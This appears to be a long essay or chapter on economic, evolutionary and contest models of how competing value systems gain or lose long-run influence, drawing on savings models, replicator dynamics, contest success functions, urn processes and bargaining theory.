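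A household with capital keeps its wealth steady only if the interest rate equals its discount rate. It saves when interest is higher than that and spends its capital when interest is lower. Suppose three households have discount rates of 2, 3 and 4 per cent and the interest rate starts at 5 per cent. All three save at first, which adds to the capital stock and lowers the interest rate. Somewhere below 4 per cent the least patient household starts spending its capital, and below 3 per cent the middle one does too. The economy can settle only at 2 per cent, when the most patient household has no reason to save more and the others have no capital left. This happens no matter who was richest at the start. If households tie for most patient, they share the capital, and their starting positions affect how much each one gets.

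Owning all the capital gives a household far from all the influence, because the other households in Becker's model still earn wages. According to Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, capital has historically earned between 20 and 40 per cent of income in developed countries. At those shares, the households without capital would still receive most of the income.

Trammell and Patel argue that wages have also kept inequality in check. Machines need workers, so when the rich accumulate more machines, interest rates fall and wages rise. Full automation would end this, because robots would stay useful however many there were, and nearly all income would go to the robots' owners. Eventually almost everything would belong to those who were wealthiest at the time of the change, or their heirs, and in particular to those who saved most and invested for the long run. Starting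 shares would still matter to some extent, because someone with no capital when wages disappeared would have nothing to reinvest, however patient they were.

A side that falls behind in this way can still grow richer. Suppose the return stays at 5 per cent and two households have discount rates of 1 and 3 per cent. In a standard version of the model, their wealth grows by 4 and 2 per cent a year respectively, so both get richer for ever while the less patient household's share approaches zero. A side that cares only about its own comfort might never object, but one that cares how the universe is used would have lost almost everything.

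### A faster rival

Patient people may want very different things. Christiano expected the values of people who care about the distant future to be only modestly worse than his own, by his own standards. In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) criticises him mainly for overlooking fanatics such as religious extremists, Nazis and Maoists, who have also had strong views about how the world should be far into the future.

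He models the spread of values with the replicator equation, which biologists and game theorists use to describe how the proportions of different types change:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which it spreads, and f̄ is the average rate, weighted by the groups' shares. A group's share grows if the group spreads faster than average and shrinks if it spreads more slowly. New members can come from births or conversions. If people are weighted by their influence, xᵢ becomes a share of influence, and the savings example is a case of the same equation, with the two rates about one percentage point apart.

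With two groups, the one that spreads faster always takes over in the end. Crawford starts with a group that shares Christiano's values, has 1 per cent of the population and spreads 10 per cent faster than everyone else. He writes that it would reach 5 per cent within 7 years if each step of the model is a year, or within 7 decades if each step is a decade. The equation gives about 17 steps. His figures for a 50 per cent advantage (10 per cent of the population within 5 years and 60 per cent within 10) do fit the equation, so the 7 may be a misprint for 17. The correction matters most if the steps are decades, because the group would then have to keep its advantage for about 170 years to reach 5 per cent.

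Crawford then adds a group of fanatics. They start with 0.2 per cent of the population but spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the group with Christiano's values and 1 for everyone else. The table shows the three groups over 20 steps.

| Step | Christiano's values | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 7% | 4% | 89% |
| 8 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
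| 16 | 4% | 96% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.01% |

The group with Christiano's values peaks at just over 20 per cent, soon after the eighth step. By then the fanatics have pushed the average rate up to 1.5, and after that the group spreads more slowly than average. After 20 steps it is almost back to where it began. Its own rate never changed, and over the first eight steps it seemed to be doing very well. Spreading faster than most people is therefore not enough to win if even a tiny group spreads faster still.

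Crawford admits that a fanatical group is unlikely to keep such an advantage permanently. In another of his examples, ten fanatical groups start with 9.5 per cent of the population each and take turns spreading fastest. At each step, one spreads at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8. The group with Christiano's values starts with 5 per cent and spreads steadily at 1.5. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the steady group, yet once each has had a turn, the steady group has more than 90 per cent of the population. A group's average rate over the whole period decides the outcome, so brief surges matter little unless they lead to something permanent.

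It is hard to judge whether fanatical values would spread faster on average. Crawford suggests that careful, impartial values may naturally appeal to more people only in peaceful and prosperous times. Fanatical movements offer a simple message and a strong sense of belonging, and they have often grown quickly when people were afraid. He gives Nazism as an example, though such growth can be short-lived, as the Nazis lost power after 12 years. He also doubts that fanatics will stay behind in technology, and thinks they would have fewer scruples about using it. He concludes that nobody has a principled way to put probabilities on these rates, particularly for the distant future.

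### What caring about the future costs

Even without fanatics, the people who care most about the far future might not be the ones who shape it. Crawford argues that they may hesitate to do anything drastic because they take the stakes seriously, know how little they can foresee, and suspect that they might change their minds about what is valuable. Someone with short-term aims may not hesitate, and can still change the distant future by accident, for instance by redesigning an institution for personal gain. Crawford's example is Donald Trump, whom he considers short-term in outlook but whose decision to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement could have had long-lasting effects.

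This objection is stronger against drastic action than against saving. A cautious person can save money without knowing what it will be for. But if a few bold decisions settle who controls the future, the cautious side's savings may come too late.

Tomasik accepts that altruists who plan far ahead could remain competitive, but he doubts that they would do better than selfish people who also plan well. Corporations and rich families already have great influence over governments, and he can't see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them. The savings table partly supports him. If one side spends a tenth of a per cent of its wealth each year, a perfectly patient rival that starts with 1 per cent of the wealth would still need 4,593 years to catch up. Selfish people might also become very patient if they expected to live for billions of years. Tomasik's default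 guess is that the long-run balance between egoists and altruists will look something like the balance among today's elites.

He expects much of today's kindness to disappear if competition becomes intense, because it comes from emotions that natural selection hasn't yet had time to remove. Cooperation among powerful agents would survive because it benefits them, but concern for animals and other powerless beings might not.

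The economist Robin Hanson thinks that impartial kindness can undermine itself. In *For Long-Term Influence, Pick A Side*, he argues that values can't survive alone. A community devoted to a particular literary style needs families that raise people who like reading, a nation that protects them and industries that supply what they need. Everyone belongs to several such groups, including a family, a city, a profession and a religion, and each competes with rival versions. People who help everyone equally give less to their own groups, which then do slightly worse. The inclination to help everyone equally also does slightly worse, because those groups carry it.

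If one of 100 equal-sized groups gave away 1 per cent of its resources every year, split equally among all 100, each group would receive the same amount, including the giver. The giver would therefore fall behind the others by about 1 per cent a year, and its share of the total would halve in about 70 years. A group that gave the same amount only to its own members would lose nothing.

Hanson thinks groups can make deals that benefit all of them, provided each is ready to put itself first when no deal is possible. He warns only against helping everyone in the obvious, direct way. A patient altruist could avoid much of the lost growth by reinvesting now and giving later, but would still depend on a country whose laws protected the investment. A reputation for generosity can also attract new members, and in the example the generous group would keep its share if they added 1 per cent a year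 to its growth. Hanson suggests that ordinary morality has worked roughly like this, with associates on average making up for the sacrifices people made for others.

### A winner that nobody chose

The winner may not be any of the original sides. Assadi uses the rise of farming to show how competition can produce an evolutionary future. Farmers displaced hunter-gatherers because farming yields more food from the same land, which made farmers more numerous and more likely to win conflicts between the two. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease, and Assadi thinks most people would probably not have chosen this outcome if asked. A small advantage could have been enough. If farmers grew in number only 0.1 per cent a year faster than hunter-gatherers, they could have gone from 1 per cent of the population to half in about 4,600 years.

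Competition can also change what people want. Assadi imagines a world run by digital minds that can copy and edit themselves. Versions that work harder make more copies, and any goal that gets in the way of work gradually disappears. In an extreme case he takes from Nick Bostrom, the minds might stop having conscious experiences if consciousness didn't help them compete. In space, settlers who used resources for anything besides further settlement might similarly lose out to those who didn't. If such minds or settlers took over, all the original sides would have lost.

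Assadi's worry and Christiano's hope conflict here. Christiano's planners change their methods to keep up with rivals but keep their goals. For Assadi's scenarios to happen, goals have to change along with methods, or planners have to be too few or too weak to matter. A planner with secure values could agree to work as hard as any rival for a million years and then stop. But if each new copy is a slightly edited version of the last, the copies that exist by then may not remember the purpose of the work.

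Competition doesn't seem to decide everything in the modern world. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer, and no rival has displaced them as a result. But he suspects that this freedom from competitive pressure may be temporary. People today have far more than they need to survive, and technology changes so fast that no set of practices has time to take over before conditions change again. If growth eventually stopped, population could catch up with resources, and selection would have enough time for the most competitive practices to take over.

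A world government could prevent an evolutionary future by banning practices that were profitable but unwanted, though it would have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a small part of the time that Earth remains habitable. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without a world government, strong coordination among many powers or a strong defensive advantage, its probability is at least

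P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who put these at 50, 60 and 60 per cent would have to accept at least an 18 per cent chance of an evolutionary future. Assadi leaves out futures in which humanity dies out or loses control to AI first, so the overall figure would be lower. To get below 1 per cent, they would need to give each condition about an 80 per cent chance of holding even if the earlier ones had failed. But the calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions fail. Patient planners who kept their values fixed while competing might prevent it even then.

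### How long an advantage lasts

All of these models assume that the fastest-growing side keeps its advantage for as long as it needs to win. In practice, its rivals may copy whatever makes it grow faster. In the savings example, the small side's share stops growing at 2.7 per cent if the larger side stops spending after 100 years, and at 7 per cent if it stops after 200. Advantages also run out without being copied. Early Christianity's growth rate, for example, had to fall once there were few people left in the Roman Empire to convert.

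Some advantages are harder to copy because they are part of what a side values. Tomasik contrasts Catholicism, which forbids contraception, with the Shakers, an American sect that forbade having children. The Shakers could not have had children as Catholics did without giving up a central belief.

A side can also lose the advantage of saving if its values drift from one generation to the next. If a side reinvests everything but loses 1 per cent of its wealth each year to heirs with other aims, it grows no faster than a rival that spends 1 per cent a year on pleasure.

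A majority could also restrain a fast-growing minority. In the savings example, an annual tax of 1 per cent on the minority's wealth would cancel its advantage, and the majority would have more than four centuries to introduce the tax before losing its lead. It would have much less time against Crawford's fanatics, who go from 4 to 44 per cent of the population in four steps. But a majority that cares little about the distant future has little reason to protect its long-run influence, though it may tax savers anyway because it wants to spend their money.

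A progressive income tax can change Becker's result. Sorger (2002), in *On the long-run distribution of capital in the Ramsey model*, proved that under such a tax there are infinitely many steady states in which every household owns capital. A richer household keeps less of each extra pound of interest, so it gains less from saving more. Suppose the interest rate is 5 per cent and two households have discount rates of 2 and 4 per cent. If the patient household pays 60 per cent tax on its last pound of interest and the other pays 20 per cent, their after-tax returns are 2 and 4 per cent, matching their discount rates. Neither then wants to save more or less, so both keep their wealth.

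Population growth can have a similar effect. In *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation*, Bouché and Pakhnin (2025) study an economy that new households keep joining with no wealth. Because these newcomers have to build up capital, the interest rate can settle above the most patient household's discount rate. If it is high enough, less patient households will find saving worthwhile too. Depending on the model's parameters, either the most patient households own all the capital or others keep some. Bouché and Pakhnin also show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can move the economy from the first outcome to the second.

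So the most patient household's total victory depends on particular institutions, which voters or rulers can change. Trammell and Patel think that after full automation, almost nothing except a steeply progressive global tax on capital would stop inequality from becoming extreme. Such a tax would require the kind of strong coordination, or world government, that Assadi discusses.

Chance can also upset a plan that takes centuries. If the ratio between the two fortunes in the savings example swings up or down by about 20 per cent in a typical year, the small side still has an even chance of holding at least half after 457 years, and a 96 per cent chance of holding more than half after 2,000. Ordinary fluctuations therefore delay the result but don't prevent it. The risk of total loss is much more serious. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that war, theft or a reckless heir destroys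 the small side's fortune, its chance of lasting 457 years is about 1 per cent, no better than its starting share.

Trammell and Patel expect such shocks to become rarer if AI makes the world more stable, gives people more control over the wealth they leave behind, or lets them live for ever. If the yearly risk of total loss fell to one in 10,000, the small side would have a 96 per cent chance of surviving long enough to reach half.

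## Whether a larger share wins more than in proportion

The patient saver earns the same return on a small fortune as on a large one. In other contests, size itself changes the odds, because a large army can surround a small one and a popular creed has more preachers. The contest success function from the conquest game of Dziubiński and colleagues can describe this effect. If n sides put x₁, x₂ and so on into a contest, side i wins with probability

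p_i = x_i^r / (x₁^r + x₂^r + … + x_n^r)

The exponent r is the same as γ in the conquest game. When r is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share, and when r is above 1, the largest side's chance is greater than its share. All sides have nearly equal chances when r is close to zero, and the largest side's chance approaches certainty as r grows without limit.

| r | 60 beats 40 | 10 beats 90 | Chances of 60, 30 and 10 in one contest |
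|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 25% | 47%, 33%, 19% |
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 60%, 30%, 10% |
| 2 | 69% | 1.2% | 78%, 20%, 2% |

A high r hurts the small side most. Going from r = 1 to r = 2 raises the chance of a side with 60 against 40 by nine percentage points, but cuts the chance of a side with 10 against 90 by almost nine tenths.

Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) point out in *Economics of Conflict* that the formula assumes the odds between any two sides don't depend on who else is competing. At r = 2, a side with 60 is four times as likely to win as a side with 30, whether or not a third side takes part. But two sides can still change their combined chance of winning by forming an alliance. At r = 2, sides with 30 and 10 against a side with 60 have a 22 per cent chance between them if they compete separately and 31 per cent if they merge. At r = 0.5, merging would cut their combined chance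 from 53 to 45 per cent.

A large side may therefore be able to avoid the disadvantage of an r below 1 by splitting up, as in the strategy-stealing argument. At r = 0.5, a side with 75 against 25 has a 63 per cent chance if it stays whole and a 75 per cent chance if it splits into three groups of 25. If both sides split into many groups of equal size, each side's chance returns to its share. Small sides can't count on an r below 1 to help them unless something keeps splitting from working, for instance if all of the large side's preachers are addressing the same few people. The disadvantage of an r above 1 is harder for a small side to avoid, because it can't make itself large by reorganising.

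### What a side holds and what it commits

The x in the formula is what a side puts into the contest, which may be much less than it owns. Suppose r is 1, two sides compete for a prize worth 20 units, and each keeps whatever it doesn't spend. Each does best by spending a quarter of the prize's value, or 5 units. A side that owns 10 units and a side that owns 90 will therefore spend the same amount and have equal chances. *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation* (Hwang, 2009) recounts the economist Jack Hirshleifer's related argument that poorer sides have a stronger motive to fight, so conflict can make incomes more equal. These effects help a small side much less in a contest for everything, because the loser would forfeit whatever it had held back, which gives both sides reason to commit all they have.

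Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version for sides with unequal advantages, which multiplies one side's x^r by a weight φ and the other's by 1 − φ. If a defender with 10 units has a weight of 0.9 against an attacker with 90 units, its chance of winning at r = 1 rises from 10 to 50 per cent. At r = 2, the same weight gives it only a 10 per cent chance, equal to its starting share of the units.

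### Ratios and differences

The formula depends only on the ratio between the sides, so an army of 60,000 has the same chance against 40,000 as an army of 60 against 40. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative based on the difference:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

Here k measures how much each unit of difference counts. With k = 0.04, a side with 60 beats a side with 40 in 69 per cent of contests, the same as in the ratio form with r = 2. But a side with 10 against 90 has a 3.9 per cent chance of winning, compared with 1.2 per cent in the ratio form.

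If total influence grows while shares stay constant, the larger side's chance of winning rises in the difference form but doesn't change in the ratio form. For example, if both sides double, to 120 and 80, the larger side's chance rises from 69 to 83 per cent in the difference form and stays at 69 per cent in the ratio form. If the sides instead grow to 1,010 and 990, keeping a gap of 20 units, its chance stays at 69 per cent in the difference form but falls to 51 per cent in the ratio form.

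Hirshleifer thinks the ratio form suits a fight on open ground, with full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. The difference form suits fights where the loser has refuges, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. Under the ratio form, a side that commits nothing loses everything to any rival that commits something. Under the difference form with k = 0.04, it still gets 1.8 per cent against a rival that commits 100. A banned religion whose followers can hide in remote valleys is more like the fights that suit the difference form.

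A side may then do best by not resisting. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, a prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The side that values it more commits about 66 units and the other commits none, so they end up with 93 and 7 per cent of the prize. A side's final share can therefore depend on how much it wants the prize as well as how strong it is.

### A chance of everything or a certain fraction

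Both formulas can be read as giving either a side's probability of winning the whole prize or the fraction of the prize it gets. Hirshleifer allows both readings of p, and Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, complains that researchers often fail to distinguish them. A side's expected share is the same either way, so dividing the prize instead of giving it all to one winner can't by itself help or hurt a side on average.

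This equality holds for a single contest with given efforts. It may not hold if the sides divide all influence according to the formula and then compete again with their new shares. At r = 0.5, a side with 10 per cent against 90 gets 25 per cent in the first round, 37 in the second and 43 in the third, and approaches half. If the first round had been winner-take-all, that side would have had a 25 per cent chance of winning everything, and there would have been no second round. At r = 2, it gets 1.2 per cent in the first round and less than 0.02 per cent in the second.

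The prize rule can also change how hard people compete. *Winner-take-all and proportional-prize contests* (Cason, Masters and Sheremeta, 2020) tested this on 144 students at Purdue University. In each round, two anonymous students competed for 100 tokens by choosing an effort between 0 and 100. An effort of e cost e²/100 tokens, so an effort of 50 cost 25. A computer multiplied each effort by a random number to get a performance. Depending on the rule, it then gave the whole prize to the better performer, drew a single winner with chances proportional to performance, or split the prize in proportion to performance. Each student played 20 rounds under each rule, with randomly changing opponents. The table shows the results for the half of the sessions in which the random numbers varied less.

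| Rule | Predicted effort | Average effort | Average gain after costs | Standard deviation of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better performer takes all | 70.7 | 62.4 | 6.7 | 47.1 |
| Lottery for the whole prize | 34.6 | 51.3 | 19.7 | 49.7 |
| Shared prize | 34.6 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 16.5 |

Two rivals together spent about 61 tokens competing for 100 in the lottery, 46 when they shared the prize, and 87 when the better performer took it all. Players who cared only about their average winnings would have tried equally hard for the lottery and the shared prize. Since a player gets half the prize on average under any of these rules, average gains differed only because players spent different amounts on effort. A taste for winning may explain some of the excess spending, because nearly six in ten students were willing to pay something to win a contest whose prize was zero.

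A winner-take-all contest could therefore leave less for everyone even if expected shares stay the same. It may also deter weaker competitors from entering at all. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests* (2010), Cason, Masters and Sheremeta had 93 students add two-digit numbers against the clock. They used 24 students' scores as the opposition for the other 69, who could enter a contest for $20 or take a safe 40 cents per correct answer. Before choosing, each of the 69 saw how well their three opponents had done in an earlier round.

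| Opponents | Entered when the winner took all | Entered when the prize was shared |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker group | 91% | 93% |
| Stronger group | 25% | 43% |
| Group with a top scorer | 7% | 51% |
| All groups | 41% | 62% |

Those who entered performed about equally well under both rules, but the standard deviation of earnings was nearly five times as high when the winner took all. If followers of a small value system react like these students, many will stop competing when a dominant rival is likely to take everything, and their side's chance of winning will fall below what its resources suggest. But the students had a paid alternative to competing, and a believer who thinks nothing else matters has less reason to drop out. Even the students tended to be too optimistic, since about a third of their entries were mistakes, judged by average earnings.

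### When each new unit is a small contest

Now suppose the sides compete for one new unit of influence at a time and keep what they already have. The Pólya urn is the case r = 1. For other values of r, we can work out how the contest ends by giving each side a clock, a method devised by the statistician Herman Rubin.

A side with k units waits a random time, averaging 1/k^r, for its next one. If the sides' waiting times are independent, side i gains the next unit with the probability given by the contest formula, so this process reproduces the urn. The average time a side needs to gain infinitely many units is the sum of 1/k^r over every k from its starting size upwards, which is finite if r is above 1 and infinite otherwise.

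If r is above 1, each side would therefore reach infinity in a finite time, and one side gets there first. Its rivals have only finitely many units at that moment, so from some point on it has won every new unit. The rivals keep what they had, but their shares shrink towards zero. If r is 1 or less, no side reaches infinity in a finite time, and all of them keep gaining units for ever. If r is below 1, their shares even out. At r = 0.5, a side that starts with 10 units against 90 has on average about 36 per cent when the total reaches 1,000 units, and a little over 45 per cent at 10,000.

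When r is above 1, repeated contests give the leader a much larger advantage than a single contest does. At r = 2, a side with 40 units against 60 has a 31 per cent chance of winning a single contest for everything. If the sides compete for one unit at a time, starting from 4 against 6, the smaller side has a 12.5 per cent chance of eventually taking every new unit. If they start from 40 against 60, its chance is less than one in a thousand, because luck matters most early in the contest, as it does in the Pólya urn.

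The boundary at r = 1 can be misleading, because monopoly may take extremely long to arrive when r is only slightly above 1. Suppose one side starts with 60 units and the other with 40, and both follow average growth paths. At r = 2, the larger side has 99 per cent of the total once the total has grown about 120-fold. (This is the same growth law as in Davidson's equation for countries.) At r = 1.1, the total has to grow nearly 200-billion-fold first. Growth might stop long before then, which would leave the smaller side with a substantial share even though one side would eventually win under the model.

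A fixed total can produce the same feedback. *Mean field model of a game for power* (Karataieva, Koshmanenko and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which every player fights everyone else in each round and loses power in proportion to the others' average strength. The players' powers are then rescaled to add up to one. If sides with 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the power are all fully willing to fight, they have about 66, 27 and 8 per cent after one round. Karataieva and colleagues prove that the player who starts strongest ends up with everything, provided all are equally willing to fight and no two start with the same power. Any lead is enough because the model includes no luck.

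A less combative player can still overtake a stronger one, because in this model fighting only reduces a player's power. With two players, one that starts with 10 per cent of the power wins if its willingness to fight is less than a ninth of its rival's. This result depends on the assumption that aggression never captures anything, which would poorly describe a conquering state.

### Technologies that people adopt because others have

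The economist W. Brian Arthur developed a model of increasing returns based on urn processes. Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar (2010), in *Competing Technologies*, simulated it and then changed some of its assumptions. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one by one in random order. Half the buyers prefer A, giving it 0.8 points and B 0.2, and the other half have the opposite preference. Each buyer also adds 0.01 points to a technology for every previous buyer who chose it.

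At first everyone buys the technology they prefer, and the lead rises and falls at random. But once A is more than 60 buyers ahead, its popularity outweighs the other group's 0.6-point preference for the rival technology, and everyone buys A from then on. A lead that large takes about 3,600 buyers to develop on average. Because only the lead in number of buyers matters, a technology that is 30 buyers ahead has about a 75 per cent chance of winning, whether it leads by 80 to 50 or by 515 to 485.

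The lock-in is hard to reverse. Once A had two thirds of a market with more than 2,000 buyers, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar multiplied B's intrinsic appeal by ten and divided A's by ten, but this never broke the lock-in. Competition returned when they made the buyers who naturally preferred B indifferent to what others had bought.

Lock-in also almost disappeared when buyers couldn't perceive a lead smaller than 5 per cent of the market and followed their own preferences when in doubt. Both technologies then survived in nine runs out of ten. A lead of 60 is below that threshold once there are more than 1,200 buyers. With 10,000 buyers, a lead would have to reach 500 to be noticed, while chance alone typically produces a lead of about 100. The results were similar when buyers switched only for a gain of at least 5 per cent, which allowed for people who stick to a preference even when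 switching would benefit them slightly.

Both objections are stronger for value systems than for machines. People often don't know how many others share their values, and they may keep an unpopular faith even if they suffer greatly for it. In Arthur's model, if each group's preference were ten times as strong, the lead needed for lock-in would be 600, and reaching it would take about 360,000 new adopters on average. On the other hand, a government could make dissent harder as its supporters grew in number, which would strengthen the effect of popularity.

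### A sudden change from sharing to monopoly

Arthur's model always tends towards lock-in, but some models have a threshold below which sides share. Maurer and Huberman (2018), in *Competitive Dynamics of Web Sites*, consider websites that offer similar services to the same people. Each site gains users until it reaches its capacity. Some people who use two sites give one of them up, and a parameter γ measures how strongly this competition reduces each site's audience. For two identical sites whose audiences are fractions f₁ and f₂ of the population, the equation for the first is

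df₁/dt = f₁(1 − f₁ − γf₂)

If γ is below 1, both sites settle at an audience of 1/(1 + γ) of the population. People can use both sites, so each has two thirds of the population at γ = 0.5 and still has about half at γ = 0.99. Starting shares don't affect this outcome, and a site that starts with 10 per cent eventually draws level with the leader. If γ is even slightly above 1, the site that starts ahead ends up with everyone and the other with nobody.

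Maurer and Huberman found the same jump among 16 sites with randomly varied strengths of competition. All 16 survived when γ averaged 0.5, but one took every user when it averaged 1.5. Close to the threshold, the contest became very slow, and different sites took turns in the lead for long periods.

Among value systems, γ would depend partly on how exclusive they are. Someone can give money to both wildlife conservation and animal welfare, or combine a local cult with a larger religion. A religion that forbids its followers to practice any other makes people choose, which raises γ. If several tolerant value systems became slightly more exclusive, a stable division among them might collapse even if their resources stayed the same.

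### Measured values of r

Everything above depends on whether r is above or below 1, and there is little direct evidence. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no estimates of r for armed conflict. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013) reviews the small literature that had appeared since then and explains why r is so hard to measure.

Researchers can't observe effort directly, so they use stand-ins such as the number of soldiers, which leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Random errors in these stand-ins tend to make size look less important than it is. Effort also responds to how the contest is going. A basketball coach rests his best players once a game is safe, so Jia excluded from an earlier study any game with a lead of 20 points or more at the end of the third quarter. The leading formulas also fit most data about equally well. Two formulas may both give a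 side with 60 against 40 a 69 per cent chance of winning but differ by a factor of three on the chances of a side with 10 against 90, and the odds in such uneven contests matter most for a small value system.

Wars provide the most data. Henderson and Bayer (2018), in *Wallets, Ballots, or Bullets*, found that states with greater military capabilities are more likely to win wars against other states. But this would be true for any r above zero, so it doesn't show that they win more than in proportion. Hirshleifer sees some support for the difference form in the military historian Trevor Dupuy's studies of fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War. Dupuy's curves are steepest when the two forces are nearly equal, as the difference form predicts. The steepest point is not exactly at equality because German units fought more effectively.

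An older theory suggests a much higher r. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester considered armies in which every soldier can fire at any enemy. Each army then loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the size of the other. If the soldiers are equally good, an army of 60 destroys an army of 40 and has about 45 soldiers left, because 60² − 40² ≈ 45². The larger army always wins, which corresponds to an infinite r. If the army of 40 instead arrived in separate groups of 30 and 10, the army of 60 would have about 51 left.

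Real battles are less predictable. Hwang cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle's argument that tactics and doctrine can make superior numbers almost irrelevant. Hwang also notes that researchers disagree about whether the ratio or the difference form is more plausible. Even a reliable value of r for battles might not apply to value systems, since conquered people may keep their values.

Elections offer a clearer figure. In the mid-twentieth century, political scientists noticed that seats in the British House of Commons roughly followed a "cube law": the ratio of two parties' seats was the cube of the ratio of their votes. This is the contest formula with r = 3, which turns 60 per cent of the vote into 77 per cent of the seats. Later elections departed from it. A party's extra seats also don't automatically give it extra votes next time, so the advantage need not build up as it does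 in an urn.

Jia and colleagues describe a model of persuasion in which a court weighs evidence from two parties. Suppose the court has no initial leaning and one side presents 60 per cent of the evidence by weight. If the court's probability of deciding for that side equals the strength of its case, the side wins 60 per cent of the time, as at r = 1. If the court always decides for the stronger case, that side always wins, as at infinite r. The evidence affects the court's beliefs in the same way in both cases, so r depends on how the audience turns its beliefs into a decision. A public in which people make up their own minds may split 60 to 40, while a ruler who chooses one official religion gives everything to whichever side seems more convincing, even if only slightly.

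A single r is therefore unlikely to fit every contest between value systems. If r were 2 in war and 1 in persuasion, a side with a 30 per cent share would have a 16 per cent chance of winning a war against a united rival and a 30 per cent chance of winning by persuasion. Minorities would then have a reason to keep the contest peaceful, and majorities would have a reason to threaten force.

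## Whether rivals would rather gamble for everything or divide it

A war and a peaceful division can give a side the same expected share of resources, yet the side may strongly prefer one of them, depending on how much it values each extra unit. Suppose a side with 10 per cent of all influence can either keep a tenth of everything for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of winning it all. If the side values total victory at 1 and defeat at 0, and judges gambles by their average value, the gamble is worth 0.10 to it. The value of the sure tenth depends on the side's aims.

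Suppose a side must choose between a guaranteed tenth of all resources and a one-in-ten chance of getting everything, where everything is worth 1. The gamble is worth 0.10 on average. If the first resources do the most good, value might grow with the square root of the resources held, and the guaranteed tenth is then worth √0.1, or about 0.32, about three times as much as the gamble. If every unit is worth the same, both options are worth 0.10. If each unit is worth more than the one before, value might grow with the square of the resources held, and the guaranteed tenth is then worth only 0.01.

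The same reasoning gives the smallest share a side would accept instead of gambling. With square-root returns, the side with 10 per cent would accept 1 per cent, because √0.01 is 0.10. With squared returns, it would demand about 32 per cent. The table also shows the minimum share for a rival that holds the other 90 per cent. A deal is possible only if the two minimum shares add up to 100 per cent or less.

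| Returns of the 10% side | Returns of the 90% side | Smallest acceptable shares | What the small side could get in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | Square root | 1% and 81% | 1 to 19% |
| Square root | Linear | 1% and 90% | 1 to 10% |
| Square root | Squared | 1% and 95% | 1 to 5% |
| Linear | Linear | 10% and 90% | Exactly 10% |
| Squared | Square root | 32% and 81% | No deal |
| Squared | Squared | 32% and 95% | No deal |

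A side that dislikes gambling will accept a smaller share, and its rival can take advantage of that. A small side with square-root returns might settle for 3 per cent against a linear rival. It would be better off by its own standards than if it had gambled, but would end up with much less than its starting share.

Two linear sides are indifferent between fighting and dividing, so any loss from fighting makes them prefer to divide. If a war would destroy a fifth of the prize, the small side's gamble is worth only 0.08, less than the 0.1 it would get by dividing. A small side with squared returns would rather fight than accept a tenth unless the war destroyed more than two thirds of the prize. But two such sides could avoid the war and still produce a single winner by drawing lots at odds of nine to one, if the loser could be trusted to give up everything.

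### Ecologists and animal welfarists

Tomasik argues for compromise using his example of an even contest between deep ecologists and animal welfarists. He gives each side 100 points for total victory and none for defeat, so fighting is worth an expected 50 points to each. Instead, they could agree to get rid of 60 per cent of suffering wild animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that the big animals don't depend on, while keeping some of everything for diversity. If the ecologists consider this about 60 per cent as good as total victory, each side gets 60 points for certain.

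This deal works because the two sides have different priorities. Suppose that keeping the habitats of large animals is worth 80 of the ecologists' 100 points, while clearing them is worth only 30 of the welfarists' 100, because most of the suffering is elsewhere. Keeping these habitats and clearing the rest gives the ecologists 80 points and the welfarists 70. If clearing the large animals' habitats were also worth 80 points to the welfarists, the same deal would leave them with 20, and the two scores would add up to 100, as they do on average in a fight.

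On a graph with one side's points on each axis, the average results of all-or-nothing contests form a straight line between the two total victories. The best deals form a curve that bows outward from that line, because each side can first give up what matters least to it. Tomasik illustrates this with a curve on which the ecologists get 100 − w²/100 points when the welfarists get w. If the welfarists accept 90 points instead of 100, the ecologists go from zero to 19. An equal deal on this curve gives each side about 62 points.

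Tomasik also considers a contest in which the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning. He uses John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. The ecologists then get about 88 points instead of the 80 they would expect from fighting, and the welfarists get about 34 instead of 20. The weaker side gains more, although the deal still reflects the balance of power. Other bargaining rules would give different results.

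Sides with modest wants have the most to gain from a deal. Tomasik's example is an egoist who wants one immortal copy of herself. The copy would take almost none of the universe's resources, so a deal that goes through is worth nearly as much to her as total victory. He compares such deals to insurance, which benefits both parties even though only the customer minds the risk. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* describes a similar compromise proposed by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom. Digital minds would get the vast majority of society's resources and humans a small part. This might satisfy both, because a world with digital minds would produce far more.

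### When part of the prize is worth little

Tomasik recognises that some agents would prefer to gamble. An agent might believe that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, and want to turn all the matter it can reach, M, into a single brain. To this agent, an even chance of getting all the matter is worth M²/2, but half the matter for certain is worth only M²/4. He thinks such agents are rare.

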